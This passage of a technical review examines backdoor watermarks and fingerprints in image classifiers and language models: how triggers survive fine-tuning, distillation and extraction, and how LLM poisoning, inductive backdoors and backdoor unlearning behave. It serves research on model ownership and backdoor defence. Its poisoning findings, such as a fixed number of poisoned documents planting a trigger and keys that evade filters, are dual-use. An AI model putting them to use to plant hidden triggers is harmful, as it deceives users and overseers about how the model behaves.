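| Original model | (1, −3) | 1, "yes" | −2, "no" |
| After fine-tuning | (4, −3) | 4, "yes" | 1, "yes" |
| After training on the original data again | (1, −3) | 1, "yes" | −2, "no" |

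The second weight stores the mark throughout fine-tuning, but the model's answer to a marked input also depends on the first weight, which the model uses for its task. Fine-tuning therefore hides the mark without erasing it, and training on the original data again brings it back.

The trigger response most likely depends partly on parameter directions that ordinary data barely change and partly on parts of the network that the task also uses. Fine-tuning weakened the response, so it cannot depend only on parameters that ordinary images never change. The original images then restored it, so fine-tuning had not overwritten everything that distinguished the marked network from an unmarked one.

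The balance seems to depend on the trigger. Recovery was clearest for pictures of house numbers, which have little in common with CIFAR-10 images. It was weaker for task images with text written on them, and in some cases further training reduced the success rate. Ngo and colleagues suggest that images with added text share so many features with ordinary ones that both fine-tuning and retraining interfere with the watermark.

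The type of network also matters. Mixing some of the original images into fine-tuning helped preserve several watermarks in ResNet-18, a convolutional network. In a vision transformer it did not help, and some watermarks faded faster.

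## What happens to the watermark when triggers are moved closer to the task

If extraction destroys a watermark because its triggers are separate from the task, a watermark with triggers closer to the task should survive better. Several groups have designed watermarks on this principle, and many of them survive. But the new designs often also change the labels, the number of triggers or the model's accuracy, so survival alone doesn't show that separation was the problem.

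### Pulling triggers towards an ordinary class

Jia and colleagues proposed entangled watermarking to address the weakness they had diagnosed. The owner adds a mark to images of one class and labels them as another. For example, the owner might add a white square to images of 1s and label them as 9s. Training then pulls the hidden representations of the marked 1s towards those of ordinary 9s.

The tool for this is the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how well two groups of representations separate. Let $h_i$ be the representation of image $i$ at some layer and $g_i$ its group, either "trigger" or "ordinary 9". For $N$ images the loss is

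$$\mathrm{SNNL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/\tau}}$$

The fraction is close to 1 when an image's nearest neighbours all belong to its own group. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. With two triggers, two ordinary 9s and $\tau=1$, three arrangements give:

| Arrangement | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Fraction | Loss |
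|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| All equally far apart | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Square, each group on opposite corners | 1.41 | 1 | 0.16 | 1.86 |

The owner wants the groups to mix, so training subtracts this loss:

$$L=L_{\text{cross-entropy}}-\kappa\sum_{l}\mathrm{SNNL}_l$$

The sum runs over the network's layers, and $\kappa$ sets the weight given to mixing relative to correct labels. Jia and colleagues use this formula only for batches that combine triggers with ordinary images of the target class. Between these batches, the network trains normally on ordinary data.

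In the test, a copier had the original model's training images without the triggers, and trained a network of the same type from random parameters on the original's answers. The success rates below are given after subtracting the rate for unmarked models.

| Task | Ordinary training: original, copy | Entangled training: original, copy | Accuracy lost to entangling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.98%, 0.31% | 99.90%, 65.68% | 0.12 |
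| Fashion-MNIST | 98.76%, 8.96% | 87.83%, 58.10% | 0.17 |
| Spoken words | 98.67%, 3.55% | 96.49%, 41.65% | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 75.60%, 5.68% | 94.24%, 24.63% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 19.90%, 7.83% | 25.74%, 18.74% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 8.37%, 8.31% | 67.87%, 21.55% | 0.26 |

On average, copies gave the owner's label to 5.77% of triggers after ordinary training and 38.39% after entangled training. The copies in the entangled case had their own random starting parameters and never saw a trigger, yet they matched far more triggers than unmarked models did, so claim 5 does not hold for every backdoor watermark. The results do support the claim for triggers that are separate from the task, because the mark survived better once training had reduced that separation.

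The ResNet results are weaker evidence. Jia and colleagues found it hard to entangle marked task images in these networks without confusing the two classes, so they took the triggers from other datasets. The gains were smaller, and the results varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary watermark was almost as strong in the extracted model as in the original, but it was barely present in either.

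For Fashion-MNIST, a standard outlier detector applied to the last hidden layer still flagged 99.93% of entangled triggers. It also flagged enough ordinary images to lower accuracy by seven percentage points, so the triggers and ordinary images overlapped somewhat. A trigger can evidently survive copying and still be an outlier in the network's representation.

### Building triggers from task images

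Another way to reduce separation is to change the triggers themselves. The copier wants the copy to match the original's answers on the queries. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *MEA-Defender* that if the triggers resemble those queries, the copy will learn to match the original on the triggers too.

The simplest trigger of this kind would be an ordinary image with a wrong label. Lv and colleagues reject it because customers who send similar images might also get wrong answers. They instead combine two images from different classes, such as an airplane and a car, and give the result the label of a third class. An extra loss keeps the network's outputs for these composites within the range of its outputs for ordinary images. They also train the network on airplanes and cars combined in other ways, labelled as either airplane or car, so that only the owner's way of combining them produces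 the secret label.

A picture that is half airplane and half car shares its parts with the task's images, but it is still not an ordinary CIFAR-10 image. The supports of the trigger and task distributions are probably as disjoint as before, so the theorem of Hu and colleagues about disjoint supports would still apply.

Lv and colleagues report that their watermark had an average success rate of 83.25% in extracted copies, and 64.04% when the copy was a different type of network from the original. In a direct comparison with different network types, their watermark reached 83.53%, compared with 3.37% for the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues.

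Later tests gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues planted the composite watermark in a CIFAR-10 network and extracted copies using public photographs as queries. The watermark's success rate in the copies was 92.15% when the copier received scores for every class, but 36.17% when it received only labels. On CIFAR-100, the original network gave the owner's label to 98.80% of the composites, but six copies made in different ways gave it to none. Copying can therefore remove a watermark completely even when its triggers are made from task images rather than foreign ones.

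DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues' own scheme, uses collages of four task images. It chooses the four source classes by sorting all classes into four groups by their average representations and taking the most central class from each. The target label is the one to which an unmarked network assigns the lowest probability for the collages. In the same test with public photographs, DeepTracer's success rate in CIFAR-10 copies was 98.75% with class scores and 74.70% with labels only. On CIFAR-100 it was 100% in both cases.

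The watermark may reach the copy through the copier's queries. If training on collages makes the original model give slightly higher "frog" scores to cluttered photographs, the copier will receive those scores and the copy can learn from them. Comparing the outputs of marked and unmarked originals on the same queries would show whether the scores are higher.

### How much a label can carry

Hu and colleagues argue that moving triggers closer to the task preserves the watermark but damages accuracy. They trained 20 marked networks for each scheme and tried to erase the marks by distillation, using 20% of the original training data. They counted how many copies they could still identify, using as the threshold a success rate that only 5% of unmarked models exceed. The comparison includes the class-feature watermark of Xiao and colleagues, which gives the same label to photographs from classes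 outside the task.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10: accuracy, copies identified | CIFAR-100: accuracy, copies identified | Caltech-101: accuracy, copies identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 75.6% | 96.2% |
| Abstract pictures | 94.1%, 20% | 74.6%, 65% | 96.3%, 50% |
| Logo on task images | 94.2%, 10% | 74.6%, 20% | 96.2%, 55% |
| Entangled | 91.5%, 80% | 69.2%, 100% | 82.0%, 35% |
| Two-class composites | 76.9%, 100% | 59.9%, 0% | not tested |
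| Class-feature | 93.7%, 100% | 73.4%, 100% | 91.8%, 100% |

The first four watermarks show a clear trade-off between accuracy and watermark survival on CIFAR-10, but other results don't fit this pattern. On Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs, the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by 14 points and survived less often than the watermark that used abstract pictures. On CIFAR-100, models trained with the composites lost both accuracy and the watermark. The class-feature watermark survived every time with a moderate loss of accuracy, even though its triggers come from outside the task.

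To explain the trade-off, Hu and colleagues prove a bound on what a predicted label $\hat Y$ can reveal. Let $Y$ be the correct label, $Y_w$ the owner's label and $C$ the number of classes. Then

$$I(\hat Y;Y_w\mid Y)\;\le\;H(\hat Y\mid Y)\;=\;H(\hat Y)-I(\hat Y;Y)\;\le\;\log C-I(\hat Y;Y)$$

The first step holds because $\hat Y$ cannot carry more information than its own remaining uncertainty. The last step holds because a choice among $C$ labels has an uncertainty of at most $\log C$. With ten equally common classes, identifying the correct class every time takes all 3.32 bits of the label, leaving none for the watermark.

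The bound is correct, but it applies to inputs where one label has to convey both messages. A watermark needs the owner's label only on triggers and the correct label only on other inputs. If the network can distinguish the two, it can learn both without a trade-off. The trade-off should therefore be worst for triggers the network can barely distinguish from ordinary images.

Hu and colleagues' own watermark avoids the conflict by leaving the top label unchanged. A secret key splits the other classes into two groups, and the owner checks which group has the higher average score. In the distillation tests, Hu and colleagues identified every copy on all three datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. What a copy inherits depends partly on how much of the original's output the copier can see. When copiers received only labels on CIFAR-100, the team could identify only 55% of the copies,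 and the copies' accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.5%.

### The test with 250 rotated images

Hu and colleagues tested their bound on CIFAR-10 with 250 rotated images from a single class. In one version, all the images had the same wrong label, and in the other, each had a random label. The unmarked network was 93.83% accurate and gave the owner's label to 9.20% of the triggers.

| | One fixed wrong label | Random labels |
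|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | 82.52% | 91.55% |
| Success rate in the original | 95.47% | 92.27% |
| Success rate after distillation | 46.53% | 13.07% |
| Success rate after fine-tuning | 10.13% | 16.13% |

This seems to separate learned rules cleanly from memorised examples. "Rotated images of this class are frogs" is a rule, which a distilled copy might learn along with the rest of the original's behaviour. Random labels follow no rule, and after distillation their success rate was only a few percentage points above the unmarked network's.

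The loss of accuracy suggests another explanation. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a network that mislabelled one whole class would lose up to ten points. The original network lost 11.31 points with the fixed label. It may have learned to give the wrong label to much of that class, whether or not the images were rotated. A copier who sent ordinary images of the class would then receive the wrong label, and the copy would learn it like any other.

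This explanation fits the drop in success rate after fine-tuning, to about that of an unmarked network, because training on correct labels would quickly repair an error affecting a whole class. Distillation instead trains on the original network's answers, including its errors. Accuracy figures for each class would show whether the explanation is correct.

The experiment also doesn't test the bound very well. All 250 triggers have the same correct label, so $I(\hat Y;Y)$ is zero among the triggers, and the bound leaves the full 3.32 bits for the watermark. The bound therefore doesn't predict a loss of 11 points.

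Margin-based watermarking, a scheme by Kim and colleagues, gives better evidence about rules and memorised points. It assigns random labels to ordinary task images and trains the network to place those images well away from the boundaries between classes. The triggers are therefore about as close to the task as they can be. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the watermark's success rate was 100% in the original network but 10% in both kinds of copy, the same as in an unmarked network. Yang and colleagues found rates between 1.28% and 21.76% in four CIFAR-10 copies made with real images, compared with 10.24% in an unmarked network.

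Foreign triggers with random labels did no better. Poursiami and colleagues used geometric patterns for the image tasks and random numbers for the others, and all 48 of their extracted copies failed verification. On MNIST, the copies of ordinary neural networks agreed with the originals on 98.51% of task images but matched an average of only 5 of 50 triggers, the number expected by chance.

Poursiami and colleagues attribute this to the triggers lying outside the task distribution. But Kim and colleagues' triggers are task images, and they disappeared in much the same way. In both schemes, no rule predicts a trigger's label from the other triggers. Moving such triggers into the task distribution seems to help very little unless the copier happens to send the triggers themselves, as in DAWN.

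### Foreign pictures that survive

Triggers that share a label don't always survive extraction, and their closeness to the task is a poor guide to which ones will. Ngo and colleagues extracted copies of CIFAR-10 networks marked with 200 triggers, all labelled "airplane". The table shows the triggers' success rates in copies of two types of network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The last column is for a method that trains the network to keep its mark even if its parameters change slightly.

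| Trigger | ResNet, ordinary training | ResNet, entangled | Transformer, ordinary training | Transformer, robust to parameter changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images with text | 1.5% | 8.5% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Task images with noise | 0.0% | 65.5% | 4.5% | 47.0% |
| Task images with adversarial changes | 19.5% | 65.0% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18.0% | 69.0% | 27.5% | 96.5% |

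House numbers are the furthest of these triggers from the task, yet they survived better than task images with text added in all eight combinations of network and training method that Ngo and colleagues tried. If separation from the task were the main cause of loss, house numbers should have survived worse.

The copier's other data probably explain part of this. The copy learns from thousands of images of ordinary trucks to call a truck with text on it a truck, but no images in the task conflict with the owner's label for a house number.

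Chance may explain another part. Yang and colleagues found that unmarked CIFAR-10 networks gave the owner's label to 18.56% of unrelated images but only 6.39% of task images with an added mark. Ngo and colleagues report no such rates for their triggers, so the 18.0% for house numbers could mean that no watermark survived. The 96.5% is less likely to be chance, because copies of the same type of network reached only 27.5% when the original had ordinary training. But triggers with a shared label tend to succeed or fail together, so single copies could differ greatly by chance.

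The queries are another reason for caution, because the copier sent the original model's own training images and received only labels. When the original classified an image correctly, it returned the label that any correctly labelled dataset would contain. The copier's data could therefore contain traces of the watermark only in the original's mistakes. Jia and colleagues also let the copier use training images, but their results are more reliable because they subtracted the rate for unmarked models.

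The class-feature watermark gives stronger evidence that foreign pictures can survive. For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used 250 photographs and kept both the photographs and their classes out of the queries. The watermark's success rates were 94% and 88% in the two sets of copies they tested, compared with 12% in unmarked networks. These rates count triggers given either the owner's label or a second label that they tend to receive after attempts at removal. The watermark reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points. In copies of text and speech classifiers, its success rates were at least 94%.

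Xiao and colleagues train the network to bring these photographs closer to the task in its hidden layers, so their success is compatible with the idea that separation inside the network matters. But it counts against the idea that a watermark that uses foreign inputs is bound to be lost.

### What the copier sends, and how good the copy is

The same watermark can survive one kind of extraction and disappear in another. Yang and colleagues used abstract pictures as triggers for a watermark in a CIFAR-10 network. An unmarked network gave the owner's label to 9.66% of these pictures. A copy extracted using slight variations of a few training images did so for 10.26%. Copies extracted using public photographs did so for 43.78% when the original returned class scores and 25.18% when it returned only labels. Photographs from outside the task presumably revealed more about how the original treats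 unfamiliar pictures.

This result could also conflict with the distinction between shared and individual labels. If Yang and colleagues kept the random labels of Adi and colleagues' scheme, the copy recovered a large share of them from answers to other images, which is hard to explain if each label was memorised as an isolated point. If the pictures shared a label, the result is less surprising.

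A high watermark success rate is weak evidence of copying when the copy performs badly. In one attack, the copier had no real images and used a program to synthesise queries. DeepTracer's success rate was 100% on CIFAR-10, but the copy classified only 25.85% of ordinary test images correctly. A network that labelled every image "frog" would also score 100% on the triggers, and 10% on the task. The copy's success rate should be compared with that of equally poor copies of an unmarked original, since the rate for a well-trained unmarked network is a poor guide to theirs.

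Yang and colleagues' test of the entangled watermark shows that the success rate can be misleading. The original model gave the owner's label to only 19.44% of triggers, but one copy gave it to 79.75%. The copy probably didn't inherit a stronger watermark than the original had. It was 53.97% accurate, so it may just have overused the target label.

The number of triggers also varies. Adi and colleagues used 100. Jia and colleagues recommend a trigger set about half the size of the ordinary training set, and Yang and colleagues used collages for 10% of the data in the second half of training. A model trained on more triggers with the same label might learn a more general rule, whether or not the triggers are close to the task.

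These differences may explain why results for the same scheme disagree so much. On CIFAR-10, the entangled watermark had a net success rate of 18.74% in the copies made by Jia and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues found 99.65%, compared with 17.53% in unmarked networks. Yang and colleagues found 13.02% with public photographs and class scores.

### Changing only the training

The cleanest tests keep the triggers and labels the same and change only the training, as Yang and colleagues did with their collages. An unmarked network gave the owner's label to only 0.07% of the collages, while copies of a network trained with only the usual trigger loss gave it to 82.30%. Adding a loss that draws images with the same label together and pushes different labels apart raised the rate to 94.61%. Choosing the collages that best survived a simulated theft raised it to 98.75%. Most of the survival was therefore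 present before any attempt to couple the triggers to the target class.

Another experiment used the coupling loss without the usual trigger loss. The original model still gave the owner's label to 64.38% of collages, but the copy gave it to only 5.58%. The copy lost almost all of the watermark, even though the triggers were made of task images and training had drawn them towards their target class.

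Xiao and colleagues ran a similar comparison of three losses for their foreign photographs: the soft nearest neighbour loss, one that directly maximised the cosine similarity used in their entanglement measure, and one that kept the triggers close to one another.

| Extra training | Entanglement | Accuracy of the original | Success rate in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.70% | 57.33% |
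| Triggers kept together | 0.04 | 93.40% | 68.67% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.13% | 73.33% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 93.31% | 92.00% |
| Cosine similarity, triggers kept together | 0.75 | 93.26% | 91.33% |

The rise from 57.33% to 92.00% is the best evidence here that separation contributes to watermark loss, because the triggers, labels and type of network stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed. But more than half of the watermark survived without any entangling. The soft nearest neighbour loss produced nearly as much entanglement as cosine similarity, yet its success rate was 19 points lower and it reduced accuracy more.

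Jia and colleagues expected that removing an entangled watermark would harm the model. Xiao and colleagues have since removed such watermarks with little loss of accuracy, which implies that a trigger response can share representations with the task and still be separated from it.

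## Triggers and memorisation in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text and repeats. The owner's label is therefore a continuation, such as a particular word or sentence. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an unrelated model would almost never match a random one-token response by chance, and even one match in ten would be strong evidence of copying.

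Claim 1 is harder to apply because the task distribution is so broad. A chatbot's users may send computer code, misspelt questions or three languages in one sentence, and few inputs except random strings clearly lie outside that. On the other hand, a language model provides a direct measure of how unusual a text is. The perplexity of a text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

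A perplexity of 40 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

### Planting a key and a response

Researchers usually call an ownership mark of this kind a fingerprint. The owner chooses pairs of a secret key and a response, and fine-tunes the model to give each response after its key. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) minimise the usual cross-entropy loss on these pairs. To protect the model's other abilities, they mix in text from the original model and move the parameters partway back to their original values after every step.

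In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, Nasery and colleagues used 16-token keys and one-token responses. Keys made of random tokens did the least damage to the model's benchmark scores. The researchers explain that such a key is an "extreme outlier", so memorising it does not affect useful tasks. Their other results fit this explanation less well, because ordinary English keys did less damage than moderately strange ones. Interference therefore does not simply decrease as keys become less like ordinary text.

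The choice of response also affects how many pairs can be added without harming the model. With English keys and random responses, the model's scores dropped significantly after 256 pairs, which is very few for a model of this size. Nasery and colleagues then chose responses that were plausible but uncommon under the original model, with an average probability of 1.4%, and could add 24,576 pairs with little loss. The spare capacity described in claim 2 therefore depends on what the model has to store. An absurd response to an ordinary sentence contradicts what the model has learned from similar sentences, much as the label "frog" on a truck contradicts what a model has learned from similar images.

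The owner picks each plausible response at random from only three candidates, so an unrelated model could match up to a third of the responses by chance. The owner therefore needs more matches to prove ownership.

### Strange keys and ordinary keys

If further training on ordinary text barely affects outliers, strange keys should survive it better than ordinary ones. Nasery and colleagues found that random-token keys did survive better than English keys with random responses. But when they planted 1,024 English keys, 77% survived with plausible responses and 8.9% with random ones. Both sets of keys were ordinary English, so the difference must come mainly from the responses.

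*FPEdit* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) compares several kinds of key. Its natural-language keys are short phrases such as "MODEL OWNER", paired with the response "MICROSOFT". The under-trained tokens in the table are vocabulary entries that a model has rarely seen in training. The success rates are averages over four models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute and trains only a small set of added parameters.

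| Keys and method | Perplexity of keys | Success before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text, ordinary training | 1,813 | 93.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Under-trained tokens, ordinary training | 6,792 | 89.5% | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| Natural phrases, ordinary training | 43 | 72.8% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Natural phrases, direct editing | 43 | 100% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

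The under-trained tokens are the most unusual keys in the table, but they survived least well. Full fine-tuning left them intact in one model and erased them in the other three. The average success rate of natural phrases planted by ordinary training did not fall, although Wang and colleagues describe these phrases as fragile. Their rate was lower than that of garbled text mainly because it started lower.

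Direct editing changes selected weights by solving an equation instead of training. Wang and colleagues restrict the change to directions that the model's representations of ordinary text barely use. Jia and colleagues' three-neuron network stored its watermark in the same kind of free directions, but Wang and colleagues' key is an ordinary phrase. A response can therefore be separate from the task in the model's weights even if its key is not an outlier among texts. When Wang and colleagues used the same method to plant garbled keys, only about 7% worked. Their settings may suit natural phrases, so this does not show that garbled keys are hard to plant in general.

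*Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement that may explain why strange keys last. During fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the average gradient on a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, was about 340 times larger for tokens in English keys than for tokens in garbled ones, so fine-tuning hardly changes the embeddings of the garbled tokens. But the model's response to a key also depends on later layers, which process all text, and the poor survival of under-trained tokens suggests that unchanged embeddings are not enough to preserve that response.

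Strange keys are also easy to detect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary prompts had an average perplexity of 26 or 60, depending on the dataset, so a simple filter could pick out the garbled keys. Cui and colleagues mix words from several less common languages to make keys with an average perplexity of 96 and gradients about 24 times smaller than those for English keys. In their largest model, the keys' success rate fell from 99.6% to 87.8% after fine-tuning on general instructions. Cui and colleagues planted these keys with their own editing method and gave each rival method different keys, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the keys.

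Natural phrases can set off the response by accident. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) tested such phrases inside other text and, according to Cui and colleagues, found a false activation rate of roughly 60% when the phrase ended a sentence. Wang and colleagues found no false activations in 1,000 ordinary prompts, but few of those prompts are likely to have contained the phrases. The accidental activations count somewhat against claim 3, because the model responded to the phrases in sentences it had not been trained on, though it may still have recognised only the exact phrase.

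### Fingerprints in distilled models

Distillation into a model with different starting parameters tests claim 5, but surviving fine-tuning does not. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed keys as isolated memorisation and use a whole topic, such as mathematics problems, as the trigger instead. Their model phrases its conclusions on that topic using a private set of sentence structures. The owner asks 100 new questions on the topic and checks whether more than 22 answers match those structures. One student model passed this test although only 5% of its distillation data came from the topic.

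As with DAWN, the copier unknowingly sends the triggers, but here the student learns a behaviour that carries over to new questions. Neither claim 1 nor claim 3 holds for such a fingerprint.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 on the ownership test, up from 0.31 before distillation, for a Llama 2 student that learned only from a Mistral model's answers to ordinary prompts. The score rose even though the test's keys can contain unnatural fragments of text. The two models come from different families, so shared starting parameters can't explain the result. The method appears to search for prompts that already produce the desired answer instead of training the model to give it. If so, the response is a by-product of the model's ordinary behaviour, and a student that copies that behaviour may copy the response too.

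### Noise and backdoors in small models

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared two kinds of altered training sequence in small models. Some of these models learned arithmetic sequences, such as repeated multiplication by 7 with a fixed modulus. The researchers made noised sequences by randomly raising or lowering some of the numbers by one, and backdoored sequences by replacing everything after a trigger with one repeated token. They counted a sequence as memorised only if the model, given its start, produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

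Sakarvadia and colleagues found that their language models learned every backdoor within five epochs but memorised noise only gradually. In a four-layer arithmetic model, the final memorisation rate was 99.5% for backdoors and 34.7% for noise, even though they followed the noise models for up to 3,500 epochs and the backdoor models for only 500.

A likely reason is that the noise contains much more information than the backdoor, which is a single rule. If each position has a 10% chance of changing, up or down at random, then 50 positions contain about 28 bits of noise, and the model has to store different noise for each sequence. Sakarvadia and colleagues call both "memorisation", but they tested the backdoor in the arithmetic models on triggered sequences that they had left out of training. The 99.5% figure therefore measures generalisation and is evidence against claim 3.

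Repeating the comparison on Wikipedia text gave 100% for backdoors and 13.1% for noise. This result is harder to interpret because the backdoored examples were repeated 100 times and the noised ones 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, depending on the group.

The same models also provide mixed evidence on claim 4. In the Wikipedia model, five methods that switch off selected neurons all eliminated the memorised noise but left the backdoor at 100%. In the arithmetic model, one of those methods eliminated the backdoor while lowering accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.4%. A trigger response may therefore depend on a small set of neurons in one model but not in another, although a failed search does not prove that no such set exists.

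### A near-constant number of documents

In the largest experiment on how models learn triggers, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Although larger models received proportionally more ordinary text, a small, fixed number of poisoned documents was enough for the models to learn to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

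The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of about 22, yet the effect stayed much the same. Under the quadratic-neuron theory, a drop of that size would require a trigger about twice as strong. Larger models may make up the difference by learning more from each example.

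The constant number does not by itself distinguish memorisation from feature learning. If ordinary text does not affect the trigger response, as the outlier account implies, then adding more of it should make no difference, whether the model has memorised documents or learned a rule.

Souly and colleagues' test of the backdoor is more informative. They added the trigger to 300 passages that the models had not seen in training. The gibberish in each training document was also different, so the models had no fixed continuation to recall. They had learned a general rule that gibberish follows the trigger, which is evidence for the feature account.

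A backdoor can be quite specific to its trigger. In further experiments with a model of 6.9 billion parameters, the trigger switched the output from English to German, but similar-looking phrases mostly did not. Later training on ordinary text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the earlier backdoor training had mixed triggered and ordinary examples.

### When clean data strengthen a trigger

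A model can also acquire a triggered behaviour that its training examples do not show. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names that have gone out of use since the 1830s. The model then behaved like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. The paper also introduces inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the response by generalising from its training data. Such a backdoor would contradict claim 3, because there would be no triggered example to memorise.

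In another of their experiments, a model trained on 90 examples adopted a persona with or without the trigger. When the researchers added 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a model hardly learns the triggered behaviour until it also trains on ordinary examples.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student that started from the same model and trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The student now answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. None of the lists contained any German. Training for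 longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

The result holds even when the teacher and student do not share parameters. Clarke and colleagues added the name Michael to 600 requests for old bird names, and an 8-billion-parameter model then gave 19th-century answers to Michael 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 requests for modern bird names from other users, the rate rose to 71.9%.

They also tested an MNIST classifier, which makes the result easier to compare with image watermarks. They put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The other training images were correctly labelled, unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network classified almost all new patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, but only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 raised the latter rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled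 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

Without the clean digits, the network can't tell whether the label 7 belongs to the patch or to the digits 0 to 4, because they always occur together. The clean digits settle the question. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a small regression model. Let $w$ be the weight of the task, $v$ the weight of the trigger, $n_p$ the number of triggered examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. If the clean examples closely match the triggered ones, training minimises

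$$n_p(1-w-v)^2+n_c\,w^2+a\,w^2+c\,v^2$$

Triggered examples call for the behaviour, clean ones call for its absence, and the last two terms keep the weights small. The penalty $c$ on the trigger is much larger than $a$, because a single name is a weak signal compared with the whole task. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$v=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}$$

A new prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so $v$ is the share of the behaviour it produces. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$:

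| Triggered examples | Matching clean examples | Share of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 250 | 100,000 | 0.14 |

When clean examples are plentiful, $v$ approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of triggered examples but not on their share of the data. This may help explain Souly and colleagues' result, since ordinary text is always plentiful in their training. However, Clarke and colleagues did not test training from scratch, and their model does not explain some results. For example, a second language model learned the German response from about 50,000 triggered lists without any clean ones.

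These experiments are strong evidence for the feature account. If a network only stored each triggered example, it is not obvious why matching examples without the trigger would help, yet in these experiments they determine whether the trigger becomes a feature that works on new inputs. The kind of clean data also matters, since replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero.

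### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

If each trigger response had its own neurons, removing one response should leave the others intact. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six language models with up to eight backdoors each. The triggers were sequences of three uncommon words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two put it in capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and then tested the other triggers.

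In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so the suppression was not just forgetting. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, but removing them weakened some of the others.

These results do not fit a strict version of claim 4, since the backdoors evidently share something. Bouger and colleagues also cite work on another of their models, in which the components that respond to a French trigger largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that memorised wrong answers can build on the computation of correct ones. The fixed sentences are the closest to an ownership fingerprint. Their resistance may mean that they are more separate, but then it is unclear why removing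 them affects other backdoors.

To explain the transfer, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed each component's activity on a given trigger, and compared this with the changes from removing that trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the changes, the weaker the backdoor became, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models. This is weaker support for a shared mechanism than it seems, because any training that stops the response to a trigger must change the model's activity on that trigger, so some similarity to a successful removal is expected. The measure also records only the size of each change, not its direction.

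The triggers' shared form is another possible explanation, since a model that learns to ignore one sequence of three odd words may learn to ignore others like it. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one.
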